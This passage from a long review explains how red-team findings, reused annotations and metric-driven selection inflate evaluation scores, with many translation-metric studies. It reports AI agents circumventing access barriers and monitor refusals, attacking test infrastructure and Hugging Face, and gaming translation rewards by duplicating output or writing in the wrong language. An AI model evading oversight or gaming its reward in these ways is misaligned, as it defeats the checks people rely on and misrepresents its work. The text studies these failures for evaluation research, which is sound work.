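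Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that OpenAI built after training had ended. In one, the model ran into a barrier during office work, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. In another, a monitoring system had just refused the model permission for an action. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of cases and Astra never did.

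OpenAI couldn't have fitted Astra to a test that didn't exist yet, so these results are good evidence that Astra learned something general that carried over to the new test. They don't show that red-team findings were responsible, because OpenAI had changed many parts of Astra's training at once.

### Repairing failures and counting them

The argument for training on every known failure is that other people can find whatever a red team has found, so a developer who left a serious fault in place would be exposing users to it just to keep a test uncontaminated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes this argument for a web browser with a built-in agent, where the aim is to find and patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

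Old failures also remain useful as tests after they are fixed, because they can come back. Software developers rerun tests for old bugs whenever they change a program, a practice called regression testing. OpenAI found that the faster version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a test made from known jailbreaks, although some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes.

The old cases can't show how many failures remain. Suppose red-teamers find 100 ways to get harmful replies and training eliminates 95 of them. The regression test gives the same result whether 20 other ways exist or 2,000. If there are only 20, the model has become much safer, but if there are 2,000 and training hasn't affected them, a determined attacker will barely notice the difference.

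OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how easily the same findings can be used for both training and evaluation. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and some of them led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. OpenAI writes that it strengthened its monitoring by "improving and measuring it against" a set of jailbreaks that the institute had found. A better score on that set would confirm that the monitoring had improved against those jailbreaks, but it would be little evidence of how well the monitoring would handle the next set the institute finds.

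Tests built from old failures also favor new models in comparisons. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, and the Astra system card notes that those earlier models should therefore be expected to score lower. A new model that was no more robust overall might still do better on these prompts, because nobody selected them for working against it. OpenAI reports that, on its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI chose those attacks in the same way, some of the gap comes from how it selected them.

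Once developers have fixed enough of the failures on a red-team list, the list no longer distinguishes between models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had to remove the jailbreak examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

Both positions are right about different things, and they conflict only over individual findings, because a finding used to train the model can't also test it fairly. A developer can fix every failure it knows about, then test the model with new attacks or with a test set that was set aside before training. New attacks from the same source only partly solve the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited with images. The model's training data is therefore less likely to include failures of these kinds, and a test by GPT-Red would tend to miss them too.

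### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI says it has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.3. For Astra, half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that had generated no training data. OpenAI also kept the attackers in the test with longer conversations out of training, and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained with.

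The system card doesn't give a similar description of the held-out attacker in the fixed test, so readers can't judge how new those prompts were to the model. It also mentions regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier rounds but doesn't state whether they were in Astra's training data.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how one test related to an incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That test checks whether a model given a nearly impossible hacking exercise will attack the surrounding test equipment to get an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

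OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to target this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere. It adds that zero failures on the test doesn't prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Anthropic's system card is less specific about who tests the models. It says that crowdworkers help improve them through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which lists training and evaluation together, and it doesn't explain in that passage which conversations the company trains on and which it keeps for testing. Anthropic writes that its outside testers' input contributes to risk assessments and launch decisions, but that passage doesn't say whether the company also trains on their findings.

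Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on two risks to the company's own evaluations: contamination, where information from a test gets into training, and "Goodharting", where a measure becomes unreliable because training has targeted it.

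## How reused annotations leak into later evaluations

Contamination is easiest to notice when the training data contain copies of the test items, but old annotations can also leak into a later evaluation through its source texts, automatic metric, error definitions or annotators' working methods.

### Test items that the model has already seen

Suppose that 20% of an audit's test items were also in a system's training data. The system makes errors on 5% of these items and on 20% of the others. The auditor will measure an error rate of

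0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 1% + 16% = 17%

although the true rate on new cases is 20%. The result is too low by the share of seen items times the difference between the two rates, or 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points. That is enough to reverse a ranking. A competitor that had seen none of the items and made errors on 18% of everything would finish behind this system, though it would serve users better.

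Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, found that 16 of the 50 test items for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German had German translations that also appeared in the training data. One of the models they trained scored 83.8 BLEU on those 16 items, 37.3 on the other 34, and 46.8 overall. The people who built the dataset had looked for duplicates only among the hieroglyphic texts, but different inscriptions can have the same German translation. Removing every document that supplied a test item lowered another model's score on the 16 items only from 77.9 to 73.3, because half of the translations also occurred in other documents. One of the 16, "Werde gekocht", a cooking instruction, appears 87 times in the training data.

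The difference between seen and unseen items overstates how much the models gained from memorising. Of the 16 seen items, 13 are short medical instructions like this one, which are probably easy to translate anyway. New medical papyri will also contain the same formulas, so a test without them would be too hard to represent the work of translating those papyri. Contamination also doesn't explain the 61.5 BLEU that an earlier study reported for this dataset. When Toutou and colleagues simulated the effect of 32% seen items, the score rose only from 40.2 to 46.5.

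The calculation at the start also assumes that a system does no better on the unseen test items than on new cases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open language model, on half of a test's items and then measured its accuracy on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it rose by 17 points on the items the model had seen and by 9 on the others.

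Scores on related tests mostly stayed the same, which suggests that the model had learned to handle this particular kind of item. (The related test for MuSR is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it.) In the example above, training might lower the error rate on unseen test items from 20% to 15% while users still saw 20%. An auditor who found the contamination and dropped the seen items would report 15%, which is still 5 points too low.

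### Old source texts with new translations

Because WMT's systems all translate the same texts, Zhang and colleagues' training data contained roughly ten translations of each of about 3,000 source texts. They tested their model on other texts. If an auditor had tested it on the training texts, its translations might have been new, but it would already have learned from about ten translations of each text with the errors marked.

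The closest evidence on how much training on leaked annotations would raise a translation model's scores comes from an experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), which added WMT 2023 test items to the training data of two language models. Source texts paired with their reference translations raised scores by around 9 BLEU points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by up to 30 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Source texts alone, or references alone, had no consistent effect. An annotated translation comes with its source and often shares much of its wording with the reference, so training on it would probably raise scores too, though perhaps by less.

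For automatic judges, the effect is better known, because a team at Google produced it on purpose. Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, reasoned that developers use the same few test sets again and again, so a judge only has to work well on those. Their judge is a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no extra training. When it marks errors in a new system's translation, its prompt includes a professional's marks on other systems' translations of the same source. The researchers then compared its marks with those the same professional had made on the new translation. These are the character F1 scores, averaged over language pairs:

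| Judge | WMT 2023 | WMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 33.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemini with marks from the test set, shuffled among source texts | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini with the same person's marks on a different source text | 27.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini with the same person's marks on the same source text | 51.6 | 35.6 |

On the 2023 data, the specialised judge predicted a professional's marks better than a second professional did. The judge scored 45.7 for English to German and 57.5 for Chinese to English, while the second professional scored 34.9 and 38.7.

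The judge had evidently learned one professional's habits on one set of texts rather than become better at finding errors. When Finkelstein and colleagues gave it another professional's marks on the same source texts, its scores fell to 30.8 and 38.8, about what it achieved with shuffled marks. But it did more than copy the first professional's marks. A simple program that marked every phrase that professional had marked in the other translations scored only 27.6 and 36.5. The judge could also recognise when such a phrase was acceptable in a new sentence, and it found errors that hadn't occurred in the earlier translations.

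The specialised judge is useful for comparing new systems on an unchanged test set, where marks on three earlier systems were enough to beat xCOMET. But the 51.6 doesn't measure how well the judge would do on other texts, where it would have no marks to consult, or whether the marks are right. If the professional overlooked the same mistake in a dozen translations, the judge has a dozen examples in which it counts as correct. Finkelstein and colleagues ran into this limit when they put two other people's marks in the prompt. The judge found more of the first professional's errors but also marked more text that this person had left unmarked. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that many of these extra marks were real errors the first professional had missed. A good score from a specialised judge is therefore weak evidence that a system would satisfy a different translator, and even weaker evidence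 that it translates other texts well.

### A metric that learned from the same annotations

An evaluation on new texts can still depend on old annotations. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on new texts, but MetricX-23, one of the two metrics they used, was trained on the same annotations as the model. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) report in *MetricX-23* that they trained the metric first on non-expert scores from 2015 to 2020 and then on about 114,000 MQM ratings from 2020 and 2021, plus some artificial examples.

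If the annotators of those years tended to mark a good German construction as awkward, the translation model would learn to avoid it and the metric would learn to penalise it, so the model's score would improve even though its translations didn't. Both would also miss whatever the annotators had overlooked, as would a code-writing model and a reviewing model trained on the same comments. Where the annotators were right, the overlap is harmless, because the model avoids real errors and gets credit for doing so.

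Zhang and colleagues disclose the overlap and point out that their other metric, COMET-20, was not trained on these marks. According to *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022), COMET-20 was trained on non-expert scores that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019. Training with Annotations also improved the COMET-20 score, so the gain is unlikely to come entirely from quirks of the MQM annotators that both the model and MetricX-23 had learned. Training a model on the same annotations as a metric doesn't guarantee a good score from that metric either, since a model trained on preference pairs built from these marks did worse on MetricX-23 than one trained by plain imitation.

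COMET-20 can't show how much of the improvement on MetricX-23 was real, though, and it isn't a fully independent check. MetricX-23 was also trained on the 2017 to 2019 scores, in its first stage of training. If non-expert raters prefer literal translations, as Freitag and colleagues suspect, both metrics may have acquired that preference. Zhang and colleagues also used both metrics to choose which version of each model to keep, so neither metric was independent of the models it scored in the final test. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found that when one metric is used to shape a system's translations, related metrics also score that system too favourably.

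Such overlaps are probably common, since most metric developers use the same public annotations. For its 2025 contest, WMT pointed entrants to MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024, non-expert scores from 2016 to 2022 and rankings going back to 2008. Anyone who trains a translation model on WMT annotations will have trouble finding a learned metric that wasn't trained on some of the same ones.

### The same definitions of an error

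A developer and an auditor who use different texts, annotators and metrics may still work from the same list of what counts as an error. Suppose a developer trains a model on red-team records that cover 14 categories of harm, and an auditor writes new prompts for the same 14. If the list omits some harm, such as treating speakers of a dialect as less trustworthy, neither the training nor the test will cover it. The model can get a perfect score, and neither the developer nor the auditor could tell from the result that the list was incomplete.

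For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-team datasets. Ten of them reused existing datasets and often adopted the definitions of harm that came with the data. Some chose a dataset because earlier publications had used it, which made their results comparable but also passed on the same definitions. Others used automatic classifiers to pick out harmful prompts or replies, and so adopted the classifiers' categories and cut-offs. One participant said his team had "inherited" its definition of toxicity from the paper behind such a classifier.

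Existing categories also shaped what participants saw as good coverage. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples for every category in a published list of risks, which is reassuring only if the list is complete. Another noticed that most of the more than 100 labelled harmful actions in BeaverTails, a widely reused collection, were rewordings of the same action.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that participants rarely challenged the definitions they inherited, although one, for example, removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Fifteen of the 22 participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about practice at the large AI companies. They also can't show how much the inherited definitions changed any model's score.

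A narrow list of categories may harm the evaluation more than the model. Wu and colleagues trained a model on two categories of harm, and it became safer in 12 others. They could see this only because their test included those 12.

MQM's limit of five marked errors per segment leaves a similar but smaller gap, because a sixth error affects neither training nor the score. It is reasonable to use the same definitions, since two evaluations with different ones would be hard to compare, and to train a system to meet a published standard. But a good result then means only that the system meets the standard, not that it makes few errors of any kind.

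### Annotators who start from a machine's marks

New human annotations of new texts seem to avoid most of these problems, unless an automatic judge trained on old annotations marks the errors first. Organisers can save effort by having a person correct such a judge's marks, but the new annotations will then partly reflect the old ones.

Riley and colleagues' study of re-annotation also tested this arrangement, using news text from WMT 2023 translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. Three professionals marked each translation from scratch. One of them then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also each revised marks by an automatic judge. The researchers didn't tell them where the marks had come from. One judge was GPT-4, prompted for the task, and the other was a version of Gemini trained on WMT's MQM marks from 2020 to 2022,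 which include the years that Zhang and colleagues used to train their translation model.

To test whether people trusted existing marks too readily, the researchers planted false ones in one document per language pair. They randomly picked one or two tokens that none of the three professionals had marked, and labelled them as a major error. They added these false marks to the real marks of whoever had found the most errors in that document, to make them less conspicuous.

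The professionals deleted most of the false marks, 82% in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German. They left an average of 13% and 25% unchanged, but a few people who kept many false marks raised those averages, and the medians were 8.8% and 13.5%. Over-reliance on existing marks is thus mainly a problem with certain annotators, and a system's score could depend on who checks it.

These figures may be too low for real use, because a random word is easier to dismiss than a plausible mistake by a good judge. They may also be slightly too high, because annotators miss many errors and a few of the randomly chosen words may have been actual errors.

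The marks from the automatic judges received more scrutiny than those from colleagues. These are the average results, as percentages of the judges' original marks:

| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 28.7 | 24.9 |
| Changed | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Kept unchanged | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| New marks added | 173.8 | 202.1 |

For every 100 marks a judge made, then, the finished Chinese to English annotation had about 245, of which 48 (about a fifth) were the judge's own, unchanged. For English to German, the share was about 17%. Many of these marks were presumably correct, so keeping them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

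The professionals don't seem to have stopped looking for errors the judges had missed, which was a more serious worry. Working from scratch, they had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the judges. When they started from the judges' marks, they marked about 2.5 times as many in Chinese to English and 2.8 times as many in English to German. The annotations made this way also generally agreed better with the revised human annotations than those made from scratch did. The method saved only 12% of the time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German, so better annotations are the stronger argument for it.

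The study did not test whether this arrangement favours a translation model that learned from the same old annotations as the judge. Such a model would tend to avoid the errors that the judge is good at finding, and the annotators would have to find the rest themselves. The number of errors they added suggests that they would find many of these, but a small advantage could decide a comparison between two systems of nearly equal quality.

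### What a search for matching text can find

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for passages that also appear in a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search for eight-word sequences, giving more weight to rare ones. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. The developers searched for items from 208 tests, but removed the matching documents only for the 18 tests whose results they report. An auditor who used one of the other 190 tests might therefore be testing the models on items that were in their training data.

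A search finds more matches when they don't have to be exact. In the hieroglyphic data, Toutou and colleagues found that 15 of the 50 test translations matched the training data exactly, and 16 matched when they ignored punctuation and capitals. When they required only 70% of a translation's eight-character sequences to occur in the training data, 25 matched. Searches can also miss exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers had checked for contamination and reported results on that test. They have since corrected this.

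These searches miss most reworded test items. Spiesberger and colleagues collected training examples that posed the same problem as a test item in different words, then ran the checks that several AI companies use. For one programming test, the best check removed 6.5% of the examples, and all the checks together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, another programming test, all the checks together removed 0.6%.

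The researchers had found the examples by searching for text with similar meaning and having a language model judge the closest matches. This method is slow, and preparing the text took about two days on eight specialised processors, even though it included only 1% of the data from Olmo 3's initial training. Translation can also hide a test item. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that Bloomz, a multilingual model, scored suspiciously well on a translation test, even when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it doesn't support, into a few other languages. The model had memorised the test's text in those target languages.

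For reused annotations, a text search should find repeated test items and source texts if it covers both the sources and the translations. Searching only the translations would miss an old source text with a new translation, and searching only the sources led to the problem with the hieroglyphs. Finding out whether the metric was trained on the same annotations requires a comparison with the metric's training data, as well as one between the model's training data and the test. This was possible for MetricX-23 because its developers had said which years of WMT data they used. Shared definitions of harm may not leave any matching text, so somebody has to read the two sets of guidelines side by side. In a human evaluation, nobody can tell a machine's marks from the annotators' own unless the organisers also keep the version that the annotators started from.

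## Why scores can rise faster than quality

A system's score can rise faster than its quality even when every test text is new and no old annotation has leaked. Developers use metrics to choose between translations, and anyone who chooses by score tends to pick translations that the metric overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

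### Choosing the best of 128 translations

Suppose a model writes 128 translations of the same sentence and a metric scores them. Each score is the translation's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 128 draws lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the winning translation scores about 2.6 × 1.41, or 3.7.

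Suppose the top-scoring translation scores about 3.6 above average on a metric whose errors vary as much as translation quality does. On average, half of that lead is quality and half is error. The translation is therefore only about 1.8 better than average, and a developer who reports its score claims twice the true gain. Picking the top score creates this bias because it favors translations whose errors raise their scores, even though the metric's errors average out to zero over all possible translations.

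*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the share of the winning score due to quality equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. A strong model's translations of a sentence probably differ less in quality, which would make this share smaller. If the variance of quality were 0.25, the winner would score about 2.9 but be only about 0.6 better than average.

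Under these assumptions, choosing from more candidates still improves the winner's quality, though the score also overstates that quality by more. With 1,000 candidates instead of 128, the winner would score about 4.6 and be about 2.3 better than average.

That changes if the metric occasionally makes enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error, and finds that very large errors can reverse the relationship at the top, so that the highest scores go with lower quality. Suppose one translation in 1,000 is nonsense with a quality of −5, and the metric overrates it by 15. It then scores 10, higher than any other translation. In an ordinary evaluation such nonsense hardly matters, because it raises the average score by only 0.01. But a set of 128 candidates will contain at least one such translation about 12% of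 the time, and a set of 5,000 will more than 99% of the time, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 5,000 candidates will nearly always pick nonsense.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart, the milder of two problems, to picking basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, the worse problem, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Translation researchers have encountered both.

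### Why a second metric repeats part of the error

Choosing the translation with one metric and evaluating it with another fully removes the inflation only if the two metrics' errors are uncorrelated. In that case, the second metric would show an average gain of about 1.8, which is the true gain. But if the errors correlate at 0.6, the second metric will also overrate the chosen translation, by 0.6 × 1.8, or about 1.1 on average, and will show a gain of about 2.9. That is closer to the truth than 3.7 but still far too high.

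Metrics trained on the same annotations are likely to have correlated errors. They share the annotators' blind spots, and they are trained on much the same translations, so the same odd outputs are missing from all their training data. Many also start from similar language models.

Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the scores that COMET and BLEURT, another learned metric, gave to individual translations. Some of this correlation is expected, since two good metrics should agree about quality. But if quality and error varied equally, as in the example, a correlation of 0.75 between the scores would imply a correlation of 0.5 between the errors.

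Averaging several metrics has the same limit. If the errors of four metrics correlate at 0.6, averaging the metrics reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.7, and the true gain from choosing the best of 128 rises from 1.8 to 2.0. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would fall to 0.25 and the gain would be 2.3, compared with 2.6 for a perfect metric. It is therefore more useful to combine metrics that work in different ways, and a fifth metric trained on the same annotations adds little.

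### Selecting by MetricX, and what human raters thought

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding closely resembles the example with 128 candidates. A model normally uses greedy decoding, writing the most probable token at each step. In MBR decoding, it instead writes many translations of the source, and a metric compares each one with all the others as if those were human references. The translation with the highest average score becomes the output. The idea is that mistakes tend to differ between attempts, so a translation that resembles most of the others is probably right. This fails when many attempts contain the same mistake.

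In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text, then used various metrics to select among them. Selecting with MetricX reduced the average MetricX penalty over 14 language pairs from 1.58 to 0.656. The score from the larger version of xCOMET also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5. BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1, but most researchers would attribute that to BLEU's well-known weaknesses.

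Human raters then used MQM to annotate translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. They did not generally rate translations selected with MetricX, or with any other single metric, higher than those from greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, the translations selected with MetricX were significantly worse.

In one of the Chinese texts, a customer phones to ask whether an online order has been shipped, and the seller answers "not yet" and promises to ship it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding produced an awkward but accurate translation, which received 1 MQM point and a MetricX penalty of 0.659. The translation selected with MetricX read smoothly but incorrectly stated that the seller didn't "have it in stock yet". It received 11 MQM points but a MetricX penalty of only 0.259. xCOMET also scored it slightly higher than the accurate version, while COMET and the related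 reference-free metric CometKiwi scored it lower.

The translations selected by a single metric were generally more fluent in languages with plenty of training data, but less accurate in most language pairs. These are the MQM penalties for Chinese user reviews:

| | Greedy decoding | Selected by MetricX | Selected by an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
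| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |

The pattern wasn't universal. In German translations of user reviews, selection by MetricX made accuracy much better.

Over the six language pairs, human raters did score the ensemble in the last column significantly better than greedy decoding, and it was the best system in every pair except English to Hindi. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 translations by each metric, then chose the one with the best average rank. The metrics included MetricX, COMET and BLEURT as well as simple counts of shared words and characters. They think the ensemble works because different metrics favour different bad translations. In the example of the order, COMET's lower scores would count against the "in stock" version.

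Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came largely from fluency, which modern language models already achieve without selection. That fits the arithmetic above. If the candidates hardly differ in quality, the metric's choice depends mostly on its own errors. The evidence is limited, because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one model.

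Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had already found a flaw in metrics trained on expert annotations. They used MBR decoding to choose among 100 candidate translations between English and German, and noticed that COMET often picked one with a wrong number or name. In one case, the chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. They checked the numbers by hand and found that about 4.5% were wrong when they used BLEU or a character-based metric to choose. The error rate was 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on non-expert scores and 16.6% with a version trained on expert MQM scores.

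The metric trained on professionals' judgments was the worst at avoiding wrong numbers. One possible reason is that its training data contained few of them. The translations in that data came from finished systems, which rarely get numbers wrong, whereas randomly sampled translations do so more often. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained the older COMET with artificial examples of such errors. It then selected fewer translations with wrong numbers, but still more than ordinary decoding produced.

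The problem persists. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested five metrics and three variants of MBR decoding on English-to-German translation. The score on the metric used to select translations nearly always rose most. Selecting with COMET, for instance, raised COMET by 8.0 points and BLEURT by 3.3, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and COMET by only 2.0.

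To reduce overfitting, Soetedjo and colleagues treat the table of comparisons between candidates as a broad pattern of agreement plus noise. They split the table into components using singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, and keep only the largest one, two or three. When they selected with BLEURT and kept one component, the BLEURT score fell by 1.0 point and BLEU rose by 0.6, a small effect in the intended direction. The method didn't help when they selected with BLEU. Their claim that it prevents overfitting is too strong, because most of the extra gain on the metric used for selection remained and no human judged the results. They also used a small, older translation model. With the largest set of comparisons, selecting with any of the five metrics raised the average of the others, so some of the gain was probably real.

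### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the term metric interference for cases where the metric that evaluates a system, or a related metric, also influenced the system's output. Interference is direct if the metric was used to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect if the metric influenced the model's weights, for example because it was used to select training data or provide rewards. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and tested this on translation between English and German and between English and Chinese.

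An experiment on indirect interference trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 translated sentences from a pool of 10 million. Some copies were trained on sentences selected by a metric, and another on a random sample. On English to Chinese, each metric scored the copy trained on its own selection highest. Still, most metrics scored the copies trained on selected sentences above the one trained on random data. Even BLEU rose, from 21.7 to 26.2, when CometKiwi was used to select the sentences. The improvement over random data was therefore probably real, but the scores couldn't show which metric's selection was best.

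The metrics disagreed far more about direct interference. Pombal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower write 20 translations of each text and selected among them by MBR decoding. The results for English to Chinese were as follows:

| | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 44.46 |
| Selected by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 40.21 |
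| Selected by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 39.14 |

For one language pair, COMET scores rose for COMET's selections and fell slightly for BLEURT's, and the reverse was true of BLEURT scores. MetricX scores rose in both cases, so someone who used MetricX as a neutral check would have concluded that both methods worked. The learned metrics agreed with one another for the other three language pairs.

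The averages hide how uneven the effect is. When selection by COMET changed a translation's scores, COMET and chrF, the character-counting metric, still moved in the same direction in about 63% of cases. In about a third of cases, COMET rose while chrF fell. The same distortion appeared when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024. There, a version of Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding had come first in all language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to the human judges. (WMT25 had a similar problem.)

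MintAdjust, a proposed correction, estimates the COMET score a translation would have received without interference. It trains a statistical model on translations from a system that did not use any metric to select its output, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It then applies this model to the system whose scores may be affected. If a translation's COMET score is 90 but its scores on the other metrics usually go with a COMET score of 86, the corrected score is 86.

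MintAdjust's gains over uncorrected COMET were very small. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each method's comparisons between Tower and its rivals matched those of human judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over 11 language pairs, MintAdjust scored 0.8278 and COMET 0.8277. Against only the strongest rivals, the scores were 0.6846 and 0.6775. A version of MintAdjust that used only metrics with access to a reference translation, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.8656. That result is more encouraging, but this version was the best of many tried on the same data, and all the tests concerned only Tower, which had used COMET.

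The method can't remove an error that all the metrics share, because the other metrics' scores will also be too high. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that using a varied set of metrics will reduce the error. In their results, evaluating with xCOMET or MetricX was no more accurate overall than evaluating with COMET, even though COMET had also been used for selection.

### Reward hacking in multilingual translation

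Selection can only pick from what the model has already written, but reinforcement learning can move the model step by step towards translations it would almost never have written before. When the model earns a high reward without doing the task, researchers call this reward hacking.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, encountered an extreme case while training language models to translate among 101 languages. Many of these languages have few translated texts, so the reward had to work without reference translations. For the reward they used the 2024 version of MetricX, which scored each translation from −25 to 0. MetricX did not penalise several gross faults.

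One test sentence was an English statement about safety in gymnastics that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese. Three incorrect versions got close to perfect scores: a Korean translation (−2.36), an English paraphrase (−3.08), and a Chinese translation with an invented ending about athletes not having to worry (−2.05).

One fault came from the metric's input format. This version of MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives the texts joined together. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write its translation twice, so that the second copy took the place of the reference and matched the translation exactly. By the end of training, the model did this every time, though larger models didn't learn to do it.

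Larger models instead exploited the fact that MetricX doesn't check which language a translation is in. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, with MetricX as the only reward, the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. Because the same version of MetricX supplied some of TranslateGemma's rewards, this finding also makes it more plausible that its poor results in Serbian were related to the alphabet.

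Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. The first uses a program that identifies languages, including passages that switch between two of them. A translation in the wrong language gets −25, whatever its MetricX score. The second check is for missing and invented content. A language model represents every word as a list of numbers, and the check pairs words in the source and the translation whose numbers are similar. Added words without a partner in the source lower precision, and source words without a partner in the translation lower recall. The reward for a translation in the right language is

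MetricX score + 20 × F1

where F1 combines precision and recall. The next table shows what each addition did for LLaMAX. The xCOMET figures count any translation in the wrong language as a complete failure, and the human reference translations had an average length of 62 tokens:

| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
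| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| With the language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| With the language check and word pairing | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

In the third row, the language check removed the obvious failure, and xCOMET was clearly higher than for the untrained model. But BLEU was lower than before training, because the model had learned to pad its translations. Word pairing brought their length close to that of the references and raised BLEU by almost 6 points, while xCOMET fell slightly. A developer who looked only at xCOMET would therefore have chosen the worse model.

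Word pairing is also only a proxy, and giving it too much weight lowered BLEU. On the validation texts, BLEU rose as the weight increased from 0 to 20, then fell from 19.7 to 16.7 at a weight of 25.

With the full reward, average BLEU over 1,414 language directions rose from 17.27 to 19.49. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, rated the translations 67.03 out of 100, up from 57.25. Human annotators compared translations by the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and called 34% a tie. For English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51% and called 39% a tie. The improvement is therefore real in those two pairs, although automatic scores rose less for the two other models that Liu and colleagues trained.

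Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of the same failure in *Translation with Thought*. When they rewarded a model only for its COMET or CometKiwi score, that score rose while BLEU fell sharply. The model began writing vague paraphrases and copying words from the source. When they added BLEU to the reward, both scores rose together. Adding BLEU probably did keep the model closer to the source, but it also meant BLEU was no longer an independent check. They report translation quality as the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, so two of the three scores in that average were training targets.

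Patching a reward in this way works for faults that somebody has noticed. More generally, penalising whatever a monitor flags can train a model to hide a behaviour rather than stop it.

### Where the real gains end

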